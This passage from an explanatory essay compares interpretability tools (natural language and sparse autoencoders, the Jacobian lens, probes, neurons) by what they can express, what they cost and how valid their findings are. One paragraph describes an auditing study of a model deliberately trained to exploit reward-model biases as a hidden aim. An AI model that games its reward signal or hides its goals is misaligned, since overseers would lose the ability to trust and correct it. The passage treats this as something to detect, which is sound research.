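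The method therefore begins with the strong assumption that a few short statements about the text can express what an activation contains. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with headings persisted through the main training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases. The method still depends on human choices about what a description should look like, even though it needs no labels for the activations.

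Language can express things that a list of latents can't easily capture. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data that paired translated English prompts with foreign-language answers. A list of active latents might have included "Russian" without showing whether it referred to the user, the subject or the next word.

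Natural language autoencoders also did well in an audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find this hidden aim without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

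The copy that wrote the descriptions started from the model under audit, so its weights already contained knowledge of the biases. It may have recalled some of what it wrote instead of reading it from the activation. An auditor may not mind this as long as the description leads to the hidden aim, but it matters much more to someone who wants to know which features a particular activation contains.

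Some descriptions are false. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. The themes are usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. But the rate of checkable false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even though removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones.

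Editing a description partly tests whether it is accurate. The researchers changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The edit succeeded about half the time. The description was evidently connected to what the model was about to write, but this is little evidence for or against its other claims.

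The main training for one layer of Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours. Writing 500 tokens about each activation takes hundreds of times as much compute as processing the original token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Whether cheaper methods are less expressive

The methods differ in how much they fix in advance and in the resources they need. The counts below are for one layer of a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096-dimensional activations. The last count is for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

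| Method | Fixed in advance | Learned or computed | Adjustable or computed numbers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | one concept and its labels | one direction and an offset | 4,097 | concepts nobody thought to label |
| Neurons | the network's own units | only their descriptions | none | features spread over many neurons |
| Jacobian lens | the vocabulary and the use of an average effect | one matrix | 16.8 million | unspoken processing and effects that vary with context |
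| Sparse autoencoder | sparse sums of fixed directions | the directions and the encoder | 1.07 billion | rare, absorbed or curved features |
| Natural language autoencoder | short texts in a given style | two language models | about 13 billion | anything hard to put into words |

Probes and neurons take less compute than sparse autoencoders and are also less expressive. The Jacobian lens also takes less compute, but its 128,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions allow infinitely many exact descriptions of the same activation, just as a wide autoencoder's do. It needs less compute because a single matrix and the model's existing weights determine all its directions together, whereas training can move each of an autoencoder's directions separately. Much of the autoencoder's extra compute therefore goes into choosing a dictionary, and the freedom to choose one also allows absorption, splitting and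 disagreement between seeds.

That freedom has some value. The crosscoder that Gurnee and colleagues used divided the counting curve among ten latents, though nobody had chosen a direction for the character count before training. The lens can show "forty" after a line of 40 characters when someone asks the model to count silently. It almost never shows the count without that request, so it would be a poor tool for discovering how a model decides when to break a line.

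### Cost or validity

Computation is the tighter limit for anyone who wants to monitor a model continuously. Natural language autoencoders are too slow to run on every token, and running sparse autoencoders at every layer would take more computation than running the model itself. Researchers need less computation because one group can train a tool and others can reuse it. The public site Neuronpedia (2026) offers 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with Jacobian lenses and autoencoders.

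Validity is a bigger obstacle than compute to the claim that latents are features. Most types of autoencoder failed on artificial activations with only 100 dimensions, where compute was hardly a constraint. The floor in the scaling law and the disagreement between seeds also give little reason to think that more compute alone would be enough.

Simpler methods don't escape this problem. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare it to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a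 stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

The Jacobian lens gives every token a score, so it would return a ranked list of words even for an untrained model. The lens's swapping experiments are therefore much better evidence than a convincing list. Likewise, the effect of removing or simulating a neuron is better evidence than a sensible-sounding description of it.

Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its priorities away from complete decomposition. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote that the team now concentrates on safety work likely to matter immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reasons include models' growing ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. These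 reasons mainly concern urgency, so the shift is weak evidence about whether a complete decomposition is possible.

Carefully testing a method's validity also multiplies the compute it needs. Comparing a new autoencoder with Korznikov and colleagues' three restricted versions, with three seeds each, takes 12 training runs instead of one. At the width used here, those 12 autoencoders would together contain almost 13 billion parameters for a single layer. Repeating a Jacobian lens on a model with random weights takes another 1,000 prompts, and training a probe on shuffled labels takes only a few more seconds.
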